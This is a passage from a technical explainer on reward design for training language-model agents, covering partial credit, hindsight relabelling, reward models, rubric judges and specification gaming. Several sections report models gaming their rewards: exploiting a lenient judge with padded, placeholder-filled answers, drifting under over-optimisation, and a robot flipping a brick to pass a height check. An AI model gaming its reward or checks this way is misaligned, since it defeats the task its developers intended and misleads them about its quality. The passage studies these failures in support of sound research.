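| 0.3 | 0.875 | 0.976 |
| 0.75 | 0.969 | 0.994 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.998 |

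The condition allows more discounting if the cap is lower or the route to the goal is short. It is also much easier to meet if the agent can get a higher reward at each step than at the last.

WebShop's reward already has a cap of this kind, since a near miss on the shoe request earns at most 0.75. GRPO also doesn't discount. An agent can still settle for near misses, because the theorem makes two assumptions that often fail in practice. The first is that the agent can reach the goal with certainty in a limited number of steps. In the earlier stopping example, another search could fail and use up the remaining steps, so buying the size 8 shoe was the better choice even without discounting.

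The theorem also assumes that the optimiser finds the best policy. In Shang and colleagues' simulation, policy gradient stalled on the near miss despite a clear margin between the two rewards. A cap on partial credit ensures that full success earns more, but doesn't limit how long training takes to reach it. Lowering the cap may not help much under GRPO, because GRPO's scaling magnifies small credits when no attempt in a group succeeds.

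The cap worked well in Schubert and colleagues' own experiments, in which a simulated robot arm had to push a box to a target. They turned a rough plan of the route into a reward that rose along the way to at most 0.5, and trained 40 agents with each type of reward. Some agents with capped credit succeeded consistently after about 300 practice episodes, but none with potential-based shaping or no shaping did so after 1,500. The researchers explain the difference with a toy example in which an agent reaches the right place but moves on without finishing the task. Potential-based shaping cancels the credit for getting there, while the capped reward leaves some credit for the agent to learn from.

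The theorem's worst-case bound was of little use for these results. At the researchers' discount of 0.9, a cap of 0.5 satisfies the bound only for goals within seven steps, but the arm needs about 30 steps to cross the table. The agents probably kept moving because the reward rose steadily along the plan. Schubert and colleagues warn that the reward may mislead the agent if the plan is wrong.

### Credit that fades out

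A designer can also start with generous partial credit and withdraw it later. Zhu and colleagues tried this with Planner-R1, the system they trained on TravelPlanner. Their reward for an itinerary is

$$r = S\,(\lambda_1 c + \lambda_2 h + \lambda_3 C + \lambda_4 H + \lambda_5 P)$$

*S* is a gate, equal to 1 if the plan has the required data format and 0 otherwise. The plan meets a share *c* of the common-sense rules and a share *h* of the stated needs. *C* is 1 only if the plan meets all the common-sense rules, *H* only if it meets all the stated needs, and *P* only if it does both.

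The weights, λ, are all 1 in stage 1. Stage 2 drops the two shares, and stage 3 keeps only *P*. Here are the rewards for three plans, assuming eight common-sense rules and four stated needs:

| Plan | Stage 1 (maximum 5) | Stage 2 (maximum 3) | Stage 3 (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets everything | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Repeats a restaurant | 2.875 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeats a restaurant and exceeds the budget | 1.625 | 0 | 0 |

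Zhu and colleagues state that all these weightings have the same optimal policy. This is true if the agent can produce a fully correct plan every time, since that plan has the maximum reward in each stage, but it may not be true if the agent could fail. Suppose the agent can either safely submit the plan with the repeated restaurant or try for a perfect plan and end up with an invalid one if it fails. In stage 1, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 57.5%. The threshold falls to a third in stage 2, and in stage 3 any chance is enough. Potential-based shaping would leave these choices unchanged.

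The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on 180 travel queries, with five runs for each version of the reward. Some runs used a single stage for all 500 steps. In the staged runs, the 8B model spent 100 steps on stage 1, 300 on stage 2 and 100 on stage 3. The 32B model moved to stage 2 after 50 steps. The figures are the average percentage of plans that were fully correct.

| Reward used in training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
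|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Stage 1 only | 39.9 | 42.3 |
| Stage 2 only | 13.3 | 44.1 |
| Stage 3 only | 0.0 | 44.3 |
| All three in turn | 27.1 | 47.0 |

The smaller model needed partial credit. Its training collapsed in three of five runs on stage 2 and in all five on stage 3. The larger model learned from every version of the reward, even though fewer than 1% of its plans were correct at the start. However, its results varied more between runs as the reward became sparser.

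Fading the credit out did not clearly help either model. The 32B model's best average came from the staged schedule, but the differences between its rewards were not statistically significant. The 8B model did worse with the schedule than with stage 1 alone, perhaps because the schedule moved it after 100 steps to a reward on which it often collapsed. The timing was fixed in advance. A designer could instead wait until most groups contain a full success before withdrawing partial credit. (The staged reward had mixed results in Wu and colleagues' comparison too.)

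Zhu and colleagues got their highest results by keeping the partial credit and training for longer. On stage 1 alone, the 8B model peaked at 56.4% after up to 3,000 steps, and the 32B model at 56.9% after up to 2,000. The 8B model also reached 90% of the larger model's peak with 3.5 times less computation. So partial credit did not prevent full success, but more than 40% of the plans still failed. Excessive costs were among the most persistent errors for both models, along with invented places for the 8B model and unsuitable accommodation for the 32B model, such as a hotel with a longer minimum stay than the trip allowed.

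### Turning a failure into a success

Hindsight replay changes the request without changing the reward rule. The idea comes from Hindsight Experience Replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017 for agents that learn to reach many goals. If an agent aims for one goal and reaches another, the method stores the attempt a second time as if the agent had been aiming for the goal it reached, so an attempt that earned nothing becomes an example of success.

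Zhang and colleagues adapted this to written instructions in *Replay Failures as Successes*, with a method called HiR. Take the earlier request for a short product review without commas. The model writes a friendly review of 85 words that mentions the battery but contains two commas. HiR uses it twice:

| Instruction paired with the review | Reward |
|---|---|
| Under 100 words, no commas, mentions the battery, friendly | 0 |
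| Under 100 words, mentions the battery, friendly | 1 |

The near miss gets no reward under the original request, which bans commas. Training makes the review less likely as a response to that request and more likely as a response to the same request without the ban. The difference between the two requests shows which requirement the review broke, which an average score of 0.75 would not.

For each instruction, the model writes six responses, and HiR selects two failed ones to replay. Early in training, HiR favours responses the model generated with high uncertainty, for variety. It gradually gives more weight to the share of requirements met, so later rewritten instructions tend to be closer to the originals.

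Zhang and colleagues trained three models on about 17,000 instructions with at least five requirements each. They compared HiR with an all-or-nothing reward and with the share of requirements met. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model met every requirement:

| Model and test | Untrained | All-or-nothing | Share of requirements | HiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | 71.2 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 83.6 |
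| Llama-3.2-3B, IFBench | 23.8 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 72.6 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench | 26.2 | 31.1 | 31.6 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, IFEval | 83.4 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, IFBench | 29.9 | 34.1 | 36.9 | 40.5 |

HiR did better than both rewards on all three models and all seven tests. The share-based reward beat the all-or-nothing one in 17 of those 21 comparisons, usually by about a point. Replaying randomly chosen failures also beat the share-based reward in all but one case, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the selection rule.

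### Do easier instructions bias the agent?

Deleting unmet requirements biases the rewritten instructions, because the requirements the model fails most often are also deleted most often. Suppose an instruction has two requirements, and the model independently meets one 90% of the time and the other 5% of the time. If HiR replayed failures at random, about 90% of the rewritten instructions would keep the easy requirement and only 0.5% would keep the hard one, so the replays would mostly train the model on what it already does well.

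Two features of HiR limit this bias. The original instruction stays in the training data with a reward of 0, so the model is never rewarded for ignoring a requirement the user stated. The selection rule also increasingly favours responses that meet most of the requirements. The test results suggest that the bias is smaller than the benefit, since they count only prompts on which the model met every requirement. But an average over many instructions could hide a few requirements the model never learns. If a model never puts its words in alphabetical order, for example, hindsight can't produce a response in which it does. The uneven pairs of constraints that Shang and colleagues used would be a good test of this.

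Replacing a requirement may work better than deleting it. If an agent wrongly buys the shoe in size 8, deleting the size requirement leaves a request for a waterproof shoe with a soft sole for under 90 dollars. The agent learns that the purchase is fine when the shopper doesn't mention size. Changing the requested size to 8 would be just as truthful, and doing this across many sizes could teach the agent to select the size requested.

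*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) rewrites whole requests in this way for agents that browse the web and use tools. In one example, an agent compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the price limit, which is a correct comparison for a slightly different request. The new request must be about as complex as the original, which should stop the training data from drifting towards easy tasks. Ding also warns that relabelling could multiply common types of task at the expense of rare ones.

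A model that freely rewrites requests may write one that the attempt doesn't satisfy. Ding discards attempts with serious reasoning errors and requires two different language models to approve each new request. These precautions reduced the share of wrong labels from 5.9% to 2.9%. On held-out tasks from WebArena, a test of web browsing, agents trained on both successes and relabelled failures had success rates 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points higher than agents trained on successes alone. Using the same failures without relabelling them gave success rates 12 to 13 points below those of the full method.

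Relabelling can provide a signal even when an agent makes no progress on its assigned task. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for robots that cannot yet do the target task, training them on whatever their failed attempts accomplished. This helps only if those skills carry over to the target task. If a shopping agent asked for waterproof shoes keeps buying canvas ones, relabelling its attempts as requests for canvas shoes can teach it a lot about searching and selecting options, but it still has to find a waterproof pair.

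## Partial credit compared with learned reward models and judges

A partial-credit reward needs a list of requirements, and for many requests nobody has written one. Developers often use a reward model instead, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs. The usual training method assumes that a person prefers output *A* to output *B* with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

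where *r* is the network's score for an output. A lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the person prefers *A*.

Only differences between scores affect the predicted choices, which would stay the same if 10 were added to every score. A score of 2.3 therefore means nothing on its own. By contrast, a WebShop reward of 0.75 for the right type of product means that the purchase met three quarters of the requirements. A developer can look up which check failed and whether it should have failed.

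The reward model's advantage is that it can pick up qualities nobody listed. If shoppers tend to reject uncomfortable shoes, a model trained on their choices can learn to score comfortable shoes higher. A WebShop-style reward gives full marks to a shoe that meets all four requirements, even if it is uncomfortable.

A rubric scored by a language-model judge lies between rule-based partial credit and a learned reward model. The score is usually a sum over a written list, like WebShop's reward, but the judge can assess things that rule-based checkers can't, such as medical soundness.

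### How reward models fail under optimisation

Reward models tend to become less reliable the more a model is optimised against them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators so that they could compare the reward they optimised with the one they wanted. They tracked the gold reward against KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward first rose with the square root of the divergence and then declined.

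*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how a reward can look accurate but mislead training. A language model writes a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature. Suppose only the bad answer has that feature, with a value of 1. The bad answer then gets the highest reward, 0.64, compared with 0.54 for the good answer and 0.36 for the mediocre one. A developer who checked a few ordinary samples would find the good answer scored above the mediocre one and see nothing wrong.

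In this example, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation:

| Optimisation | Share of bad answers | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate optimisation against a learned reward model mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, but strong optimisation finds the rare answers that the model scores too highly. If the reward model is faulty, the output with the highest reward may be bad. With partial credit and accurate checks, a full match has the highest reward, but training may settle on a near miss without ever reaching a full match.

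The rise and fall in true quality is common but not inevitable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds it across training methods and model sizes, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward doesn't always produce this pattern. For instance, a reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere does no harm. The paper also cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues on choosing among the outputs of a model already in use, where true quality could also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

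### Rubrics against a single mark

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) states its claim in its title. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related claim, using as baselines language-model judges that gave each answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The experiment therefore shows what a list adds to a judge, but provides less evidence about learned reward models.

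A language model wrote a separate rubric for each question, usually from a reference answer. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential criteria, the right formula and a recommended dose of about 150 milliequivalents, as well as three important criteria, an optional one and a pitfall to avoid. In the version that adds up the criteria, each essential criterion has a weight of 1, each important one 0.7, the optional one 0.3 and the pitfall 0.9. An answer that meets every criterion except the dose would earn a high reward of 0.81, even though this near miss could hurt someone.

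Another version, called implicit, shows the judge the whole rubric and asks for one mark from 1 to 10. In one comparison, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They tested it on 1,000 others:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Single mark, no reference answer | 23.9 |
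| Single mark, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Implicit rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Implicit rubric, written by physicians | 34.8 |
| Implicit rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9 |

A rubric alone raised the score by 8.1 points, a reference answer alone raised it by 7.8, and the two together raised it by 12. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving the judge expert knowledge, in either form.

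HealthBench favours this method because it also scores answers against a rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so a model that had learned to produce answers this judge scores highly would have kept that advantage. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, avoids most of this problem. On that test, the best rubric reward beat the single mark without a reference by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

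The implicit version, whose judge is given the list but doesn't report which criteria the answer met, did best overall. This weakens the case for item-by-item auditing. In the ProRubric experiments, one overall mark similarly did about as well as grouped criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also found that a fixed set of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference to the score, which was 37.2% either way. They suspect that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes an answer will contain.

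### How reliably judges apply a criterion

An audit's reliability depends on the judge's verdicts. In *Autorubric* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch present a toolkit that has a judge assess one criterion at a time and give a written reason for each verdict. They used it to score three research assistants from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 931 criteria, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges disagreed on about 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or depth.

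The judge's specific weaknesses matter more in training than its average accuracy. In another test of 100 chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash's overall scores ranked the responses much as the reference labels did, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But it identified only 14% of the responses labelled as too long, compared with 70% of those labelled as too short. If a judge like this supplies the reward, a model can add text and lose little reward, even when the rubric has a criterion against excess length.

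### When the judge is wrong

A rubric reward can rise without real improvement if the judge gives undeserved credit or the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measure these causes separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). To find judge errors, they compare the training judge with a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the same responses and rubrics. To find gaps in the rubric, they have the stronger models compare responses with and without the rubric.

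They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

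| Training judge | Medical, unfounded share of new credit | Science, unfounded share of new credit |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judge was wrong on 17% of ordinary medical responses, but 65% of the new credit it gave in training was unfounded, because training reinforces whatever the judge overrates. For larger models, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, this share again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316.

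The researchers sorted 53,447 of these errors by type. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. For example, a criterion might require both a drug's dose and the length of treatment, and the judge would pass a response that gives only the dose. The judge made these errors despite instructions to pass a criterion only if the response met every part. An all-or-nothing reward built on such verdicts would still reward near misses within a single criterion, even though its formula gives them no credit.

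In another 35% of cases, the judge credited something that the response only implied, or passed a claim that lacked the explanation or qualifier the criterion required. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Developers could therefore write criteria to avoid these errors, for instance by splitting a two-part criterion into two separate ones.

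Using a panel of three large models throughout training takes a lot of compute, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge. They sample responses from the model with the rubric in its instructions, then compare how probable the model makes those responses with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more the model has learned to follow the rubric without being given it. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward. In training with the weak judge, it peaked midway, near the point where the panel's reward peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

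The same test showed that the model could already meet most of the criteria if it knew them. Given the medical rubric as instructions, the untrained model earned 0.75 from the panel. When it was trained with the weak judge and never saw the rubric, it didn't get above 0.38. Much of what a model learns from a hidden rubric is how to guess what the rubric probably contains, which favours including anything that might be on it. In WebShop, by contrast, the shopper states the requirements and the agent has to satisfy them.

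### When the rubric is incomplete

Even when trained with a strong judge, the medical model became worse in ways its rubrics didn't measure. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained model with the original on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of them when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On 304 of the 432 prompts with no tie under either method, the panel preferred the trained model when it used the rubric and the original when it didn't.

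The panel's marks without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria about errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share met for errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The number of incorrect claims also rose, and no rubric can list every false statement a response might make.

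This evidence is weaker than it looks from the two headline percentages. When judging without a rubric, the panel was instructed to count false claims and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. That may be sound for medicine, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to errors and unwanted content, the overall mark fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The judges are all language models, each training set-up was run once, and nobody changed the balance of a rubric to test whether the balance caused the decline.

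A better training judge cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, according to one panel member. But a more accurate judge does not fix gaps in the rubric, so a developer who upgrades the judge will still need to compare some responses without the rubric.

### Rubric Dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit by removing a random share of its criteria at each training step. They calculate the reward from the remaining criteria, always keeping at least three. They score all responses to a prompt on the same reduced list because GRPO compares those responses with each other. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

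The first experiment measured the problem with two judges. GPT-4o-mini provided the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded test responses every 20 steps. When Qwen3-8B was trained on medical questions without dropout, both judges' scores on HealthBench-Hard rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount would produce a constant gap, so the widening suggests that the model was learning to exploit the cheaper judge. Late in training, its responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

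Dropout leaves the expected advantage unchanged apart from its scale, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but it adds noise. If *f* is the share of criteria hidden, the variance it adds to a response's lead over its group is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where *w* is a criterion's weight and δ is how far the response's verdict on that criterion differs from the group's average. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. With half the criteria hidden, the variance is 4 for the first response and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gives a noisier signal than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

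The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, in per cent:

| Model and test | No dropout | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

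The science results are fairly convincing, but the medical gains may be noise. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of these settings, the 4B medical model with half the criteria hidden. The second run scored 23.1, which eliminates the three-point gain in the table. Hiding too many criteria also hurt performance, as the 8B medical model scored 27.7 with about 60% hidden, below the run without dropout.

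Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The 8B science model peaked at 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with half the criteria hidden, and even with dropout its late average was more than 12 points below its peak. Stopping training near the peak would have helped more, but a developer can only do that with a stronger judge or some other check during training.

Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, so a shortcut can still earn credit when dropout hides one of them. One rubric, for a question about the age at which children commonly get a particular elbow injury, has three criteria that each require the response to explain that the injury becomes less common after about age five. If dropout hides eight of the 16 criteria at random, there is only a one in ten chance that it hides all three. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together.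 It scored higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain was in the 4B medical setting, but the other run of ordinary dropout in that setting scored higher than both runs of Block Dropout.

Hiding criteria doesn't reduce the average credit for near misses. Suppose a response meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria, and dropout hides five. Half the time, the missed criterion is among the hidden ones and the response earns 1. The rest of the time it earns 0.8, so its average is still 0.9. Dropout is meant to reduce a model's reliance on particular criteria, and a designer who wants to discourage near misses would still need a gate or a bonus.

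### Reward models that undervalue mediocre outputs

Developers usually choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of examples in which it scores the output people preferred above the alternatives. This measure treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. But a mediocre output can delay training for a long time (Theorem 1), so a reward model that scores such outputs too low may lead to a better language model than one that scores them correctly.

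Shang and colleagues turn this into a measure called harm-aware ranking accuracy. For a prompt with a preferred output *y*⁺ and a rejected one *y*⁻, the reward model passes if

$$r(y^-) < \max\{r(y^+),\ \bar{V}\}$$

where *V̄* is the average reward that the language model currently earns on that prompt. Ordinary accuracy would require *r*(*y*⁻) to be below *r*(*y*⁺).

Suppose a language model earns an average reward of 0.5 on a request for a product review. A reward model gives 0.2 to a review that people preferred and 0.3 to one they rejected. The ranking is wrong, but both reviews score below average, so training generally makes neither more likely, and the harm-aware measure does not penalize the error. If the preferred review was a near miss, its low reward may help. If the rejected review had scored 0.6, training would reinforce it, and both measures would penalize the error.

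The measure can also miss a harmful error. If the preferred review was a full match, a reward of 0.2 steers the model away from what the user wanted, but the reward model still passes. The measure can't distinguish these cases because preference data records which output people liked better, not whether either was good.

Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. They judged the results with another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences. Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would lead to the largest improvement. The pattern was similar when a GPT model compared the outputs instead.

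Accuracy still predicted improvement poorly. The rank correlation between the two stayed below 0.4 for every version of the measure and was negative in some settings. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 or stronger in either direction would arise by chance about one time in six. Weighting the examples by how likely the language model was to produce the outputs didn't consistently help, although the theory suggests that errors on improbable outputs matter little. A developer choosing between reward models would learn more from short trial runs graded by an independent judge than from either accuracy figure.

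## How near misses differ from specification gaming

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that earns high reward under the rules as written while defeating their purpose. Near misses are easy to confuse with it, because a shopping agent that buys the wrong size also earns reward without doing what the shopper asked. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the shopper would be happy with the purchase that earns the highest possible reward. If so, the reward favours the right purchase and the agent has fallen short of it; if not, the reward itself is flawed.

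### Three ways to buy the wrong shoe

Suppose a shopper asks for a waterproof, wide-fit shoe with a soft sole, in size 9, for under 90 dollars. The worker who recorded the requirements forgot to tick "wide fit", so a WebShop-style reward counts only the other four requirements.

| Purchase | Partial-credit reward | Sparse success reward | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in every way except for size 8 | 0.75 | 0 | Near miss |
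| Narrow shoe that meets the four listed requirements | 1 | 1 | Omitted requirement |
| Wide shoe in size 9 with "not waterproof" in its description | 1 | 1 | Exploited checker |

The size 8 shoe earns less than the shoe the shopper wanted, so the agent could still earn a higher reward. But it has no reason to look for a wide shoe, because the narrow one already earns the maximum.

The last shoe earns full reward because WebShop's text match checks only for "waterproof", which also appears in "not waterproof". A single purchase like this is only a checker error, but the error becomes an exploit if training makes such purchases more common.

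A sparse success reward gives no credit for a near miss like the size 8 shoe, but it still gives full reward when the list omits a requirement or the agent exploits the checker. Fixing those two problems requires a more complete list and a better check, respectively.

The test is more complicated when looking for a full match is risky, as in the earlier example of an agent that might run out of steps. The purchase with the highest reward can then be the right one even though the best policy is to buy near misses. In that case, better training would make near misses more frequent.

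### A formal test for hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether improving a policy according to one reward could ever make it worse according to another. They call two reward functions hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

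where *J* is the average total reward that a policy earns. One such pair is enough.

The average share of requirements met and the success rate ranked agents X and Y in opposite orders. The share of requirements met is therefore a hackable proxy for full success, even when the list of requirements is complete and the checkers are perfect.

The reversal depends on chance or on averaging over several requests. If each agent always makes the same purchase for a single request, a successful purchase has a share of 1, and no failed purchase can have a higher share.

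Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost universal. If the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them values every policy equally. The problem remains even among policies that are close to the best under the proxy. In the simplest version of the proof, they compare a policy with a lottery between the best and worst policies. The lottery resembles agent Y, which meets either all four requirements or only one.

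A safe proxy is more often possible when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result with the corrected condition that the policies must differ in more than one direction. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are equally important, rewarding the robot only for the attic and the bedroom is safe under their definition. Rewarding it only for the attic isn't, because it would prefer cleaning only the attic to cleaning both other rooms.

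Equal weights can also favour the worse result. If cleaning the attic is worth 1 to the owner, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, an equally weighted reward favours cleaning the attic and bedroom over cleaning only the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined. An equally weighted shopping reward has the same fault if the right size matters more than waterproofing and a soft sole combined.

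A hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if the trained policy's true reward is lower than that of a base policy, such as the model before training.

By that standard, an agent isn't hacking its reward if its success rate rises from 5% to 40% and then stalls on near misses. In the AdvancedIF experiment, however, the share-based reward left the model worse on complex requests than before training, which would count as hacking if full success is the true reward.

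### When a reward lists only some of what matters

Leaving a requirement out of the reward may do little harm if the agent ignores that requirement, but much more if the agent can gain reward by sacrificing it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this in a model where a user cares about *L* attributes of the world and the reward covers only *J* of them.

The user prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The agent keeps raising its reward towards the highest attainable value. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute not listed in the reward ends at its minimum, because if one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it further to earn more reward.

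The final state isn't necessarily bad for the user, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which it must be. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, and some unlisted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, optimisation eventually pushes the user's utility below any chosen level. Diminishing returns on every attribute, relative to its cost, are enough to meet the first condition under some further technical assumptions.

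Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The reward covers only revenue and engagement. The table follows one possible path, assuming that no amount can fall below 0:

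| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete reward helps at first, because the listed attributes start out low. The total then falls below its starting value while the reward keeps rising.

This theorem doesn't describe near misses, in which the unmet requirement is one the reward lists. It also doesn't apply directly to WebShop, because it needs a reward that keeps rising as the listed attributes improve. In WebShop, once a shoe passes the check for "waterproof", better waterproofing doesn't raise the reward. If a wide fit isn't listed, the agent therefore has no incentive to give it up for better waterproofing, and whether the shoe is wide is left to chance.

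A long rubric of things to include fits the theorem more closely, because a reader's attention is limited. In the rubric-hacking study, the medical model's answers became more complete but less concise and less accurate.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either preventing the agent from changing unlisted attributes or revising the reward as the situation changes. In the example, a designer could revise the reward when all four amounts reach 5. Both remedies are hard to apply because a designer who forgot an attribute may not know to protect or monitor it.

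### When credit for a part displaced the whole

Some well-known cases of specification gaming began with partial credit for a sensible step. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Their default reward was 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, but they also designed rewards to guide the arm through the stages of the task.

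DeepMind (2020) describes a Lego-stacking task in which the reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside. The agent flipped the brick over instead of placing it on the blue one. It earned a fixed reward for grasping the brick with its underside above 3 centimetres, according to a later comment from Krakovna in *Specification gaming*, which corrects the post's suggestion that a higher underside earned more reward.

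The height check was meant to detect a lifted brick, but the arm passed it by only turning the brick over, so the agent exploited the checker. If stacking still earned more in total, as designers of such rewards usually intend, the agent also fell short of the maximum reward. One behaviour can therefore involve both failures.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a language model to compare two long answers, using search tools to check facts, and pick the better one. Their reward was

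$$R = E + \text{sign}(E) \cdot \lambda \cdot T$$

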